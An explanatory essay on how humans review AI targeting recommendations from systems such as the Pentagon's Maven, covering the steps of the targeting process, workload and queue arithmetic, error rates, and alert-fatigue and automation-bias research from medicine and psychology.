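# Alert flooding and human approval of AI-recommended strikes

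## What does a person do when an AI system recommends a strike?

Targeting is the military work of choosing what to attack and matching a weapon to it. Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for bringing AI to this work. Its founding director, the retired Marine colonel Drew Cukor, estimates that analysts used to spend about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The programme's best-known product, the Maven Smart System, now does much of the gathering. It combines intelligence data, proposes targets and helps to plan strikes. Palantir, a data-analysis company, builds the system, and more than 100,000 personnel use it, as Harper reported in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026).

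Officials say that a person still decides when such systems are used. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, has said so himself, according to a CNN story that ABC 17 News carried. Critics at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). Who is right depends on what the person decides, when in the process they decide it, and what information they have.

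### One recommendation, from camera to attack

Suppose a drone is circling over the edge of a town in wartime. Its camera passes over a long vehicle under netting, beside a row of sheds. The vehicle might be a missile launcher, or it might be a crane lorry covered to keep the sun off. The case is fictional, but the steps come from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the American manual on targeting, and the software resembles Maven as CSIS describes it.

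Software does most of the detection. A computer-vision model trained on labelled pictures scans the video and draws a yellow box around the vehicle with the label "launcher". The box appears on a map that can also show radar returns and intercepted signals. The Maven installation at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. People have decided where the drone flies and what kinds of object the model detects, but they do not watch everything, so if the model misses a second launcher two streets away, probably nobody will look there.

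An analyst then has to identify what is in the box. Under the manual, this means turning more sensors on the object, fixing its exact position and obtaining "positive identification" from its characteristics. Software can help by displaying other images and signals from the same yard. The analyst then accepts or rejects the label, a step that CSIS says Maven makes "quick and straightforward". The picture may well show whether the object looks like a launcher, but it seldom shows whether soldiers are using it today or who sleeps in the sheds.

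For a doubtful object, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies for a second opinion, which the manual calls vetting. This is the most careful kind of review, but it is optional. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff were already advising against vetting every target, because it would strain the agencies and take effort away from the risky cases.

If the label stands, someone nominates the vehicle as a target and opens an electronic folder with the images, the coordinates and the reasons for an attack. Software stores the folder and may soon help rank the targets. *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), a magazine report reposted by the Genetic Literacy Project, includes a defence official's description of how this might work. The military would give a list of possible targets to a generative AI system, the kind of software behind chatbots,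 and ask which to strike first. Humans would vet the answer.

The legal and civilian-harm review comes next. A validation board, or a similar body, checks that the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders on when it may shoot. A military lawyer advises. Trained and certified staff estimate how many civilians the strike might hurt, using models of what each weapon does to a building of a given size and strength. Somebody compares the location with the no-strike list, a register of hospitals, schools, embassies and other protected places. Software is good at that comparison and at the blast calculations, but it relies on the data people have entered. If one of the sheds became a clinic last spring and nobody updated the register, the comparison will not show that the site is protected.

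The law requires a judgement about whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain, and no program can simply look up the answer. The Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that the decision to authorise a strike that may kill civilians will not rest "solely" on "a mechanistic or numeric process".

The recommendation finally reaches the commander or a delegate, the person people picture when they hear that "a human approves every strike". Maven can rank the aircraft and other weapons within reach by time to strike, distance and fuel, and the commander or delegate picks one and gives the order. If the expected civilian harm exceeds a set level, the decision goes up to the defence secretary or the president. For strikes planned in advance, the commander often rules on a whole draft list, and can approve, reject or change it. The manual warns that removing one target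 that looks isolated may make the rest of the list ineffective, since the targets may only matter together. This is sound military reasoning, but it also gives a busy commander a reason to keep a doubtful target on the list.

The order then goes to a crew, who keep checking the target's identity until they fire. They may still decide not to fire. After a strike, analysts assess the damage.

By this point an analyst, a board, a lawyer, a damage estimator, a commander and a crew have all had a part in the decision about the vehicle under the netting. "The human" in the official assurance is often a chain of people. Ingvild Bode, a scholar of international relations, goes further in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), arguing that the ability to decide is spread over many machines and many people, including the engineers who chose the training data.

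Whether adding reviewers makes approval safer depends on what each reviewer looks at. Suppose each reviewer misses one wrong label in ten. If three reviewers work from separate evidence and err independently, one wrong label in a thousand gets past all of them (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three open the same folder and trust the same yellow box, the figure stays near one in ten, no matter how many reviewers sign.

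### Seconds, minutes or years

How much of this process takes place depends on the time available, and the word "strike" covers very different cases.

Operators have the least time to decide when they receive a threat alert in air defence. A radar track is closing on a base, the software classes it as an incoming missile and recommends firing, and the operator may have seconds to respond. There is no target folder to read and no board to consult. Letting a real missile through or shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill people on the operator's own side. The careful work has to happen beforehand, in the design of the software, the training of the crew and the rules for firing.

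A target that appears during operations, like the vehicle in the yard, usually leaves staff minutes, sometimes hours, to act. American doctrine calls handling such targets dynamic targeting and places it within the current day's operations. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of care to it but acknowledge that staff may know less about such a target before they attack. An aircraft that carries both the camera and the weapon can complete the steps with "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". Maven shortens the steps further. Work that used to take hundreds of people hours or even days now takes minutes, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

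Reviewers have more time to examine planned targets than dynamic ones, at least on paper. Regional commands keep databases of planned targets and begin the work before any war starts, so a bridge or a headquarters may spend years on a list. The danger is that the information may be out of date by the time of the strike. The manual requires staff to confirm, before the attack, that a planned target is still where they think it is and still worth hitting, but that check can be as rushed as any in dynamic targeting. If a building changed hands in the second of the three years spent compiling its folder, a one-minute check may not catch the change.

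### Software that advises and weapons that choose

Maven is a decision support system, which is software that analyses data and recommends an action, such as striking a particular target, for a person to accept or reject. Bode separates three uses of such systems: describing what the sensors show, predicting what will happen (a vehicle will probably move tonight) and prescribing a response (striking the vehicle with a particular aircraft). An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once somebody has activated it. In an interview with Task & Purpose, David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes between "AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling the kill chain". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to hitting it.

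A human "in the loop" must approve a strike before it happens. A human "on the loop" supervises the system and can stop a strike that would otherwise go ahead, though Bode notes that they may have only a limited time to do so.

If the person does nothing, a recommended strike does not happen with a human in the loop, but it goes ahead with a human on the loop. Suppose 500 recommendations arrive in a day and the staff can examine 100. With a human on the loop, the other 400 strikes go ahead. With a human in the loop, they lapse, and the overload makes the force miss some opportunities but does not kill anyone by mistake. A flood of recommendations can cause bad strikes in that arrangement only if people approve recommendations they have not examined. The claim that people behave this way needs evidence, though critics of AI targeting sometimes treat it as obvious.

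The same equipment can be used with a human in the loop or on the loop, depending on policy, which can change. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone. It can carry out a whole mission alone, and Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop". But the company's chief executive explained in 2023 that an operator must make the final call on each attack, which puts the human in the loop.

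The person's role may already be changing. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revision of its targeting doctrine that includes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to a Bloomberg report cited in Wondrasek's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*. That wording describes a human on the loop. The Pentagon has not released the text, so outsiders cannot tell which systems it covers.

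One approval can also cover targets that nobody has individually checked. American policy lets an operator select a group of targets for a weapon, such as a particular formation of tanks. A hypothetical case in Just Security has a brigade launch a drone swarm at a formation that aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search for single tanks, a person has in a sense approved the attack, but nobody has judged whether the tank a drone finds belongs to that formation.

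### The vocabulary of error

Psychologists, engineers and soldiers use several terms for what goes wrong between a person and an automated adviser. The vehicle under the netting can illustrate all of them.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Relying on automated output more than its accuracy warrants | Older photographs show a crane on the vehicle, but the analyst goes with the label |
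| Commission error | Acting on wrong automated advice | The commander approves, and the crew destroys a crane lorry |
| Omission error | Failing to act because the automation gave no alert | The model misses the launcher two streets away, and so does everyone watching the screen |
| Algorithm aversion | Rejecting automated advice that is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement | The label is right, but the analyst dismisses it after two bad ones that morning |
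| Alert flooding | Alerts or recommendations arriving faster than the available people can check them | Forty boxes appear in an hour, and the shift can examine fifteen |
| Alert fatigue | The decline in attention to each alert as alerts become frequent, repetitive or often wrong | The analyst studies the first box closely and barely glances at the sixtieth |
| Over-authorisation | Approving strikes that an adequate check would have rejected | The older photographs would have stopped the strike, and nobody opened them |

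Alert flooding and alert fatigue often occur together, but they are separate problems. Flooding is a workload problem that can be measured by comparing the time needed to review the alerts with the time and staff available. Fatigue affects how people respond, and it can develop even when alerts arrive slowly if most of them are false. Automation bias (trusting the system too much) and algorithm aversion (trusting it too little) are opposite errors, but the same analyst may show both in one week.

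Over-authorisation is the hardest to prove, because it requires showing that a full review, which did not take place, would have rejected the strike. Approving a strike on a real launcher in ten seconds may be careless, but it is not over-authorisation if a full review would also have approved it. Civilian deaths do not prove over-authorisation either, since a patient reviewer might have approved the same strike because the register was out of date or the commander's orders allowed the loss. In those cases the fault lies in the data or the orders, and giving the approver more time would not have prevented the strike.

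### When approval is a check

Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that the phrase "human in the loop" creates a false sense of security. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (2025), she points out that putting a person in front of a machine does not by itself remove the risk and can add to it. Her example is the F/A-18 fighter. Pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The example is a fair warning against assuming that more human control is always safer, but it applies poorly to strike recommendations. Engineers can define a good launch and test it thousands of times, while whether a particular vehicle is a lawful target today depends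 on facts that may not be in the data.

Bode worries that the person at the end of the process becomes "ornamental", reassuring the public without affecting the outcome. Approval is a real check only if the approver could have stopped a bad strike, which requires freedom to refuse, information from outside the recommendation, and time to use that information. A commander who has to explain every "no" and never a "yes" will learn that "yes" is easier. A person who sees only the yellow box can do little more than agree with it. An essay published by The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, describes a commander who has ninety seconds to decide and must answer for AI recommendations that no one in that position could fully audit.

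## How many recommendations can one person check?

An approver who is free to refuse and has the right information still needs time. How much time depends on how fast recommendations arrive and how many people share them, and a single ratio, the load, expresses this:

Load = (recommendations per hour × minutes needed per check) ÷ reviewer-minutes available per hour

A reviewer-minute is one person working for one minute, so five people supply 300 reviewer-minutes an hour. The load is the number of reviewer-minutes the checks need divided by the number available. Staff can keep up when the load is below 1, but above 1 either a queue grows or they spend less time on each check than it needs.

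Even at a load just under 1, recommendations can wait a long time for review because they come in bursts. In the simplest model of a queue, with one reviewer, random arrivals and checks of varying length, the average wait before a check begins is the average length of a check multiplied by load ÷ (1 − load). If a check takes ten minutes on average, the wait is ten minutes at a load of 0.5 and 90 minutes at 0.9, by which time a mobile launcher may well have driven off.

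A second formula gives the number of mistakes that get through when somebody rules on every recommendation:

Wrong approvals = recommendations × share that are wrong × share of the wrong ones that reviewers miss

### Five reviewers and a ten-minute check

In an invented example, five reviewers work the same 12-hour shift and receive all the day's recommendations during it. A proper check takes ten minutes, and 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong. The five have 3,600 minutes between them, so properly checking 360 recommendations a day would take all of it, a load of 1. At 600 a day the load is 1.7, and if the reviewers look at every recommendation, they have six minutes for each. At 6,000 a day the load is 16.7 and they have 36 seconds for each.

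The number of wrong approvals depends on how many errors reviewers catch when they have less time. This example assumes that a full check catches 90 per cent of wrong recommendations. If checking faster does not reduce detection, reviewers still catch 90 per cent in 36 seconds. A less optimistic assumption is that each minute of checking finds about a fifth of the remaining errors, so reviewers catch 75 per cent in six minutes and 13 per cent in 36 seconds. The most pessimistic of the three assumptions is that detection falls in proportion to checking time, to 54 per cent at six minutes and about 5 per cent at 36 seconds.

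| Recommendations a day | Time for each | Wrong recommendations | Wrong approvals if haste costs nothing | Wrong approvals if each minute finds a fifth of the remaining errors | Wrong approvals if detection falls in step with time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360 | 10 minutes | 18 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 600 | 6 minutes | 30 | 3 | 7.5 | 14 |
| 6,000 | 36 seconds | 300 | 30 | 261 | 284 |

Volume alone accounts for the rise from 1.8 to 30 wrong approvals. A force that attacks more targets with the same care will make more mistakes, and a commander may accept that. The rest of the increase comes from haste. Under the harshest assumption, a ten-minute check would have stopped 254 of the 284 wrong approvals, so those 254 are over-authorisation in the strict sense. If the reviewers also approve every correct recommendation, about 4.7 per cent of their approvals are wrong, barely better than the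 software's own error rate of 5 per cent.

If the five kept to ten minutes a check and let the other 5,640 recommendations lapse, wrong approvals would stay at 1.8 a day. At 20 seconds a check, the speed reported in Gaza, they could check 10,800 recommendations a day. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think that report of hurried approval was probably incorrect.

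Much routine work probably needs less than ten minutes per check, provided the software gathers the right data. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without any loss of rigour. This may be possible because analysts, by Cukor's estimate, used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data. If the same split held for a ten-minute check, only 18 seconds of it would be analysis, and a reviewer whose software had done all the gathering could finish comfortably in 36 seconds. But a reviewer who looks for older photographs of a yard is also gathering data, and that search may be the part of the check that exposes the error.

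### Maven's output and the people behind it

The most detailed staffing figures come from exercises. The XVIII Airborne Corps, an American army formation that deploys at short notice, refined the Maven Smart System in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which progressed from simulations to live fire at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the American cell that handled urgent targets in the Iraq war, which was backed by more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, counting decisions to either choose or dismiss a target.

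If 20 people share 1,000 decisions an hour and only one person checks each decision, they have 72 seconds for each. If two people must check it, each has 36 seconds, as in the invented headquarters at its busiest. If each check took ten minutes, the load would be 8.3, and reducing it to 1 would take 167 people. These figures are rough, because Probasco describes the thousand as a goal for firing units, so several cells may share it, and because rejecting an obvious duplicate takes almost no time. The comparison with Iraq is also limited because it concerns efficiency in an exercise, where no civilians live near the targets.

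Other claims about staffing are looser. Joe O'Callaghan, the retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, has described a classified study in which staff using Palantir's system could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the manpower, according to The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, claimed a much larger saving in a television interview that Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) replayed. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion took 50 to 100 people six months, and that in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. If everyone worked 12 hours a day, seven days a week, the time spent on each target fell from more than 100 person-hours to about five minutes.

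Sankar's company sells the software, and he did not explain what "work" covered. Savings of 90 per cent, 99 per cent and more than 99.9 per cent can hardly refer to the same task. But all three are large reductions, and the number of targets has grown as the number of people needed to produce them has fallen. In 2022, when the corps was helping Ukraine find Russian forces, it passed along 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on its busiest, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book on Maven. A European general told The Economist of a move from ten targets a day to 300, with the hope of reaching 3,000.

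Manson puts Maven's capacity at around 1,000 targets a day before the Pentagon added generative AI and 5,000 afterwards, according to GZERO Media (2026). If each check takes ten minutes, 1,000 targets a day would require 14 people working 12-hour shifts, and 5,000 would require 70. A force that adopts the faster software has to find more reviewers, shorten the checks or let most of the recommendations lapse.

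The Pentagon has instead removed reviewers from at least one part of the process. An official told The Economist that by March 2026 US Central Command's civilian harm team had shrunk to a third of its earlier size, with the heaviest losses among staff who help with planning and those in the cells that run strikes. Even if the number of targets stays the same, a cut of that size triples the workload of each remaining person.

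The largest test so far is the American air and missile campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. In written testimony to a House subcommittee that May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven and a companion data platform had enabled American forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (*Written Statement for the Record*, 2026). Harper reported that in September Stanley gave the period as 38 days. That is about 342 targets a day, or one every four minutes around the clock. On the first day, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets, or at least one every 86 seconds.

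The load formula suggests that enough people could be found to check every target, even though those intervals suggest rubber-stamping. Ten minutes for each of 342 targets comes to 57 hours of work, which the five hypothetical reviewers could do in a single shift. An hour for each would take 29 people, and an hour for each of the first day's 1,000 would take 84, which a command running a major war should be able to find.

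A headquarters may have many analysts, but it has only one commander. A single person ruling on 342 targets in a 12-hour day would have about two minutes for each. Someone ruling on 1,000 in 24 hours without sleeping would have 86 seconds for each. The workload has to be calculated separately for the analysts, the lawyers, the damage estimators and whoever gives the order, because a headquarters with plenty of analysts can still have an overloaded lawyer.

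It is hard to tell which of these people, if any, Stanley's "seconds" refer to. Elsewhere in the same testimony, Stanley wrote that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East had fallen "from weeks to hours". *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, as saying that AI tools sift data "in seconds" so that leaders can decide faster. Stanley's "seconds" most likely refer to searching and collating data too, so they are poor evidence that anyone approved a strike in seconds.

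### How often is Maven wrong?

The share of recommendations that are wrong matters as much as the number of recommendations, but much less is public about it. In tests reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts of the XVIII Airborne Corps. No newer measurement appears to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has produced computer-vision models for Maven. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists accuracy that will "meet or exceed" human performance among the objectives the agency has helped commands with. CSIS concludes that Maven has improved dramatically since the exercises of 2023 and 2024, so the 60 per cent figure probably understates its current accuracy.

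Putting the other 40 per cent into the formula as the share of recommendations that are wrong would also be a mistake. If a model finds 60 of the 100 real launchers in a set of images and also labels five lorries as launchers, five of its 65 detections are wrong, or about 8 per cent. If another model finds the same 60 but labels 60 lorries as launchers, half of its detections are wrong. Either model could be described as finding launchers 60 per cent of the time. A detection is also not yet a recommendation to strike, because analysts discard some of the bad ones first.

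Earlier accuracy figures vary widely. About a week into Maven's first combat trials in 2017, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with roughly 80 per cent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that more than half of the detections in the early deployment to Somalia were wrong. The two figures may well come from different footage and ways of counting.

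What the software has to tell apart also matters. Manson told Democracy Now! that Microsoft, an early supplier, found the finer categories too hard and settled for two, people and vehicles. Experienced drone screeners could distinguish a weapon on someone's shoulder from a grocery basket. A model that only has to find a "person" can score well without helping anyone decide whether that person is a lawful target.

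The algorithm's accuracy can also change. Probasco reports that soldiers in the corps noticed it getting worse as the weather shifted, and developers had to adjust it. The share of wrong recommendations can therefore jump overnight with no change in volume. If it rose from 5 to 40 per cent in the invented headquarters, then even at 360 recommendations a day, with ten minutes for each, the five reviewers would approve about 14 wrong ones a day instead of two, the same as in the worst result for 600 a day.

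Working from pictures, the analysts were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for the software, but that still means they were wrong about one time in six. The assumption that a full check catches nine errors in ten may therefore be optimistic if the checker only looks at the same picture again.

### A strike every four minutes

Dividing 38 days by 13,000 targets gives the interval between strikes, not the time anyone spent on a target. Separate staffs at Central Command handle the successive stages (Defense One, 2026) and work on different targets at once. In any steady process of this kind, the number of items in progress equals the completion rate multiplied by the time each item takes. If every target in the Iran campaign had spent two full days under review, the command would have had 684 targets in progress at any moment and would still have struck one about every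 four minutes.

Many of the checks took place before the war. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the opening attack as the product of "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning", according to New Kerala's *US Reveals Epic Fury*. The White House count in Klare includes 1,450 industrial targets, which are fixed sites. The first day, which had the shortest interval between strikes, may therefore also have had the longest preparation. Even so, the strike on a school in Minab that day probably resulted from outdated information.

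Haste is more plausible for dynamic targets, which appear during operations. They made up more than 4,000 of the 13,000, by Caine's count in The Free Press Journal, or about 105 a day. Hegseth told reporters that the total was 200 on one night at the end of March, according to Iran Watch's *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2026). Three people could give 200 targets ten minutes each over a 12-hour night if the targets arrived evenly. If 100 of them arrived in the same hour, checking them within that hour at the same pace would take 17 people. The Pentagon's briefings give at best daily totals, which don't show such peaks.

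The largest gap is that the totals count strikes rather than recommendations. Aircraft and bombs limit how many targets a force can hit, while the number of recommendations depends on sensors and computing power. If the 13,000 targets came from 14,000 recommendations, reviewers turned down one in 14. If they came from 100,000, reviewers turned down 87%, and the same strike total would be evidence of a strict filter. The British defence institute RUSI writes in *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* that the extent of human oversight over the AI functions in Iran "remains unclear". The totals also don't measure what Maven contributed. Manson, who has reported on the system for years, told Democracy Now! that the first day's thousand targets were "not exclusively down to AI". Israel, which uses different software, announced 1,600 targets in 24 hours in Lebanon in 2024, according to Airwars, a group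 that tracks civilian harm.

Direct accounts of people reviewing these recommendations are rare. According to GZERO Media, Manson interviewed an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them. In the formula's terms, the targeter had let the time per check fall instead of letting the queue grow. Accepting a possible target is still well short of authorising a strike, and he may have been right nearly every time.

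## Why would a flood of alerts lead to approval and not to dismissal?

The artillery targeter who clicked "accept, accept, accept" did the opposite of what most doctors do with computer warnings. Hospital software checks prescriptions and shows an alert when, for example, two drugs interact badly. Doctors dismiss most of these alerts, and the usual explanation is alert fatigue. If fatigue had the same effect in a headquarters, targeters flooded with recommendations would dismiss most of them, and those targets would not be struck. Anyone who expects careless approval instead has to explain why targeters would respond differently from doctors.

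### Doctors override most of their alerts

Clinicians override 79.8 per cent of drug-interaction alerts, according to the research pooled by O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), which pools 16 studies, puts the figure at 90 per cent. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* reports that 5.1 million prescribed medicines at two Saudi hospitals set off 4.4 million alerts, and staff overrode 95 per cent of them. But in another Saudi sample of 46,212 alerts, physicians accepted between 71 and 78 per cent, depending on the type of visit, according to *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists' Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*.

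An override may also be the right decision, and doctors who override an alert because they have information the software lacks are checking it properly. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that expert judges considered anywhere from 29 to 100 per cent of overrides appropriate. Doctors often explained that the patient had tolerated the drug before. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians accepted 40 per cent of the warnings when the patient had taken such painkillers before and 96 per cent when the patient had not. The same reasoning probably explains the difference.

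The override rate is therefore a poor measure of fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one with a working definition of alert fatigue. They recommend looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues came closer to testing the causes in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). They analysed three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York, including nearly 1.3 million reminders about vaccines, tests and similar care. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30 per cent less likely to accept any given reminder. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20 per cent of reminders would accept 14 per cent with one more per visit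 and about 10 per cent with two more. Each rise of five percentage points in the share of repeated reminders was also associated with a 10 per cent fall in acceptance.

The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no difference. Alerts competing for attention within a visit seem to do more harm than a busy practice, although an annual total is a poor measure of the pressure on a particular afternoon. The study is also observational, and patients who set off many reminders may be harder to treat in other ways.

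### The cheapest response

A tired person can skip the check and go ahead with what is already under way, which would mean overriding a drug alert but approving a target recommendation. A drug alert usually appears after the doctor has chosen a drug. Dismissing it takes a click, while accepting it means finding another drug or dose. A target recommendation appears before anyone has decided, and it proposes something the force wants to do. Approving it lets the approver carry on, while rejecting it may require an explanation.

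This account needs a qualification, because the New York reminders also proposed actions, and clinicians accepted only about one in five. A reminder about a vaccine adds a task to a visit that may be about a sore knee. One doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* described opening a patient's chart "with a very specific goal" and having no time for an alert about something else. People are more likely to approve a proposal without much scrutiny when it is part of the task they are already doing and someone else will carry it out. Both conditions apply to a commander whose current task is approving targets and whose aircrews will carry out the attack.

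The effect of flooding also depends on what happens when the operator does nothing. With a human on the loop, strikes go ahead unless the operator stops them, so neglect alone lets them through. When a human in the loop must approve each strike, ignoring a recommendation takes even less effort than clicking "accept", so flooding produces approvals only if ignoring a recommendation has consequences for the operator, such as a superior asking why a launcher is still on the screen.

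### Alarms that are usually wrong

How people respond to alerts they don't check also depends on how often they think the alerts are right. After many false alarms, they respond more slowly or stop responding, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Safety alarms are especially likely to cause it. As *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains, designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few dangers as possible, so most of the alarms are false.

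In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. About 90 per cent of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so when 75 per cent of the alarms were true, they answered roughly 75 per cent of them. This is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. When 75 per cent of alarms are true, answering a random 75 per cent of them is right 62.5 per cent of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), while answering all of them is right 75 per cent of the time.

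Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, found a sharper difference between how people respond to reliable and unreliable alarms. In their first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm flagged containers of faulty product. The students could not check whether the alarm was right. By the second half of the session, those whose alarms were right 10 per cent of the time acted on about 16 per cent of them, while those whose alarms were right 70 or 90 per cent of the time acted on nearly all of them.

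A similar difference may exist between hospitals and military headquarters. A doctor who has seen hundreds of irrelevant warnings expects the next one to be irrelevant, while an officer who has seen hundreds of correct target labels expects the next one to be correct. But the cry-wolf effect does not always appear. In the driving experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored hazard warnings whether their reliability was high or low.

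How often alerts are right depends on how common real targets are, as well as on the software. Manzey and colleagues used the same alarm throughout, which caught 80 per cent of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of good ones, and changed only the share of containers that were faulty. Suppose target-recognition software had the same error rates and scanned 1,000 vehicles. In an armoured column where 800 of the vehicles are launchers, it would flag 640 launchers and 80 other vehicles, so 89 per cent of its alerts would be right. In a town where 50 of the vehicles are launchers, it would flag 40 launchers and 380 other vehicles, so fewer than 10 per cent of its alerts would be right. An approver who learned to trust the alerts on the column would be badly wrong to trust them in the town.

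### Acting on an alert and trusting silence

The discussion so far has been about how people respond to alerts. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which means acting when the system gives an alert, from reliance, which means refraining from action when it gives none. An analyst who accepts the yellow box on the covered vehicle is complying, and one who never looks two streets away because no box appeared there is relying. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance to omission errors.

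In theory, compliance should depend only on how often alerts are right, and reliance only on how often silence is right. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) tested this on 60 students who searched blurred images for the digit 3, advised by a red or green light. Making the green "no threat" light more or less accurate did not change how far students followed the red one. But when the red light was right only 75 per cent of the time, students stopped relying on the green light, even though it was right 90 per cent of the time. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) also found that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance.

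A map full of false boxes could therefore also make analysts doubt its empty areas and spend time searching them. The students in the blurred-digit experiment trusted the light too little rather than too much, since every group would have scored better by always following it.

### When a check is worth the trouble

An approver who can look at other evidence does not have to guess. A simple rule describes when looking is worthwhile:

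Check when q × L > c

Here q is the approver's estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, L is the loss the approver expects to bear if a wrong recommendation is approved, and c is the effort of checking. L and c must be in the same unit, such as minutes of work.

In the invented headquarters, a proper check takes ten minutes, so c is 10. Suppose approvers expect the paperwork and reproach after a wrong strike to be as burdensome as 100 minutes of work, so L is 100. That is grotesquely little for a life, but L measures only what the approver expects to suffer, which may be close to nothing if nobody investigates. With these numbers, checking is worthwhile for the approver only when the chance of error is above 10 per cent. The table applies this rule to 360 recommendations a day, the most that five reviewers can check properly. It again assumes that a check catches 90 per cent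 of errors, and also that reviewers approve whatever they do not check.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | q × L, in minutes | Does the approver check? | Wrong recommendations a day | Wrong approvals a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | Yes | 72 | 7.2 |
| 5% | 5 | No | 18 | 18 |
| 2% | 2 | No | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 1% | 1 | No | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Cutting the software's error rate from 20 to 5 per cent raises wrong approvals from about seven a day to 18, because people stop looking for mistakes. The error rate has to fall below 2 per cent before the headquarters makes fewer wrong approvals than it did at 20 per cent.

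Manzey and colleagues saw something similar in their second experiment, which let 80 students check each alarm. A check took about eight seconds, showed for certain whether the alarm was right, and kept the student from other paid work. Students checked most alarms when the alarms were right 70 per cent of the time or less. When alarms were right 90 per cent of the time, students checked far less and most often acted without checking. Students with the least reliable alarm, which was right one time in ten, responded correctly to 98 per cent of alarms, compared with 87 per cent for those with the most reliable alarm.

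The rule held less well for unreliable alarms. Ignoring every alarm that is right 10 per cent of the time carries the same 10 per cent risk of error as obeying every alarm that is right 90 per cent of the time. Yet students checked nearly all the unreliable alarms and accepted many of the reliable ones without checking, even though both kinds of mistake lost them the same number of points. Missing a real fault apparently felt worse than reacting to a false one. A commander who feels the same way about a launcher that might fire on friendly troops would be more reluctant to dismiss a recommendation unchecked than to approve one unchecked.

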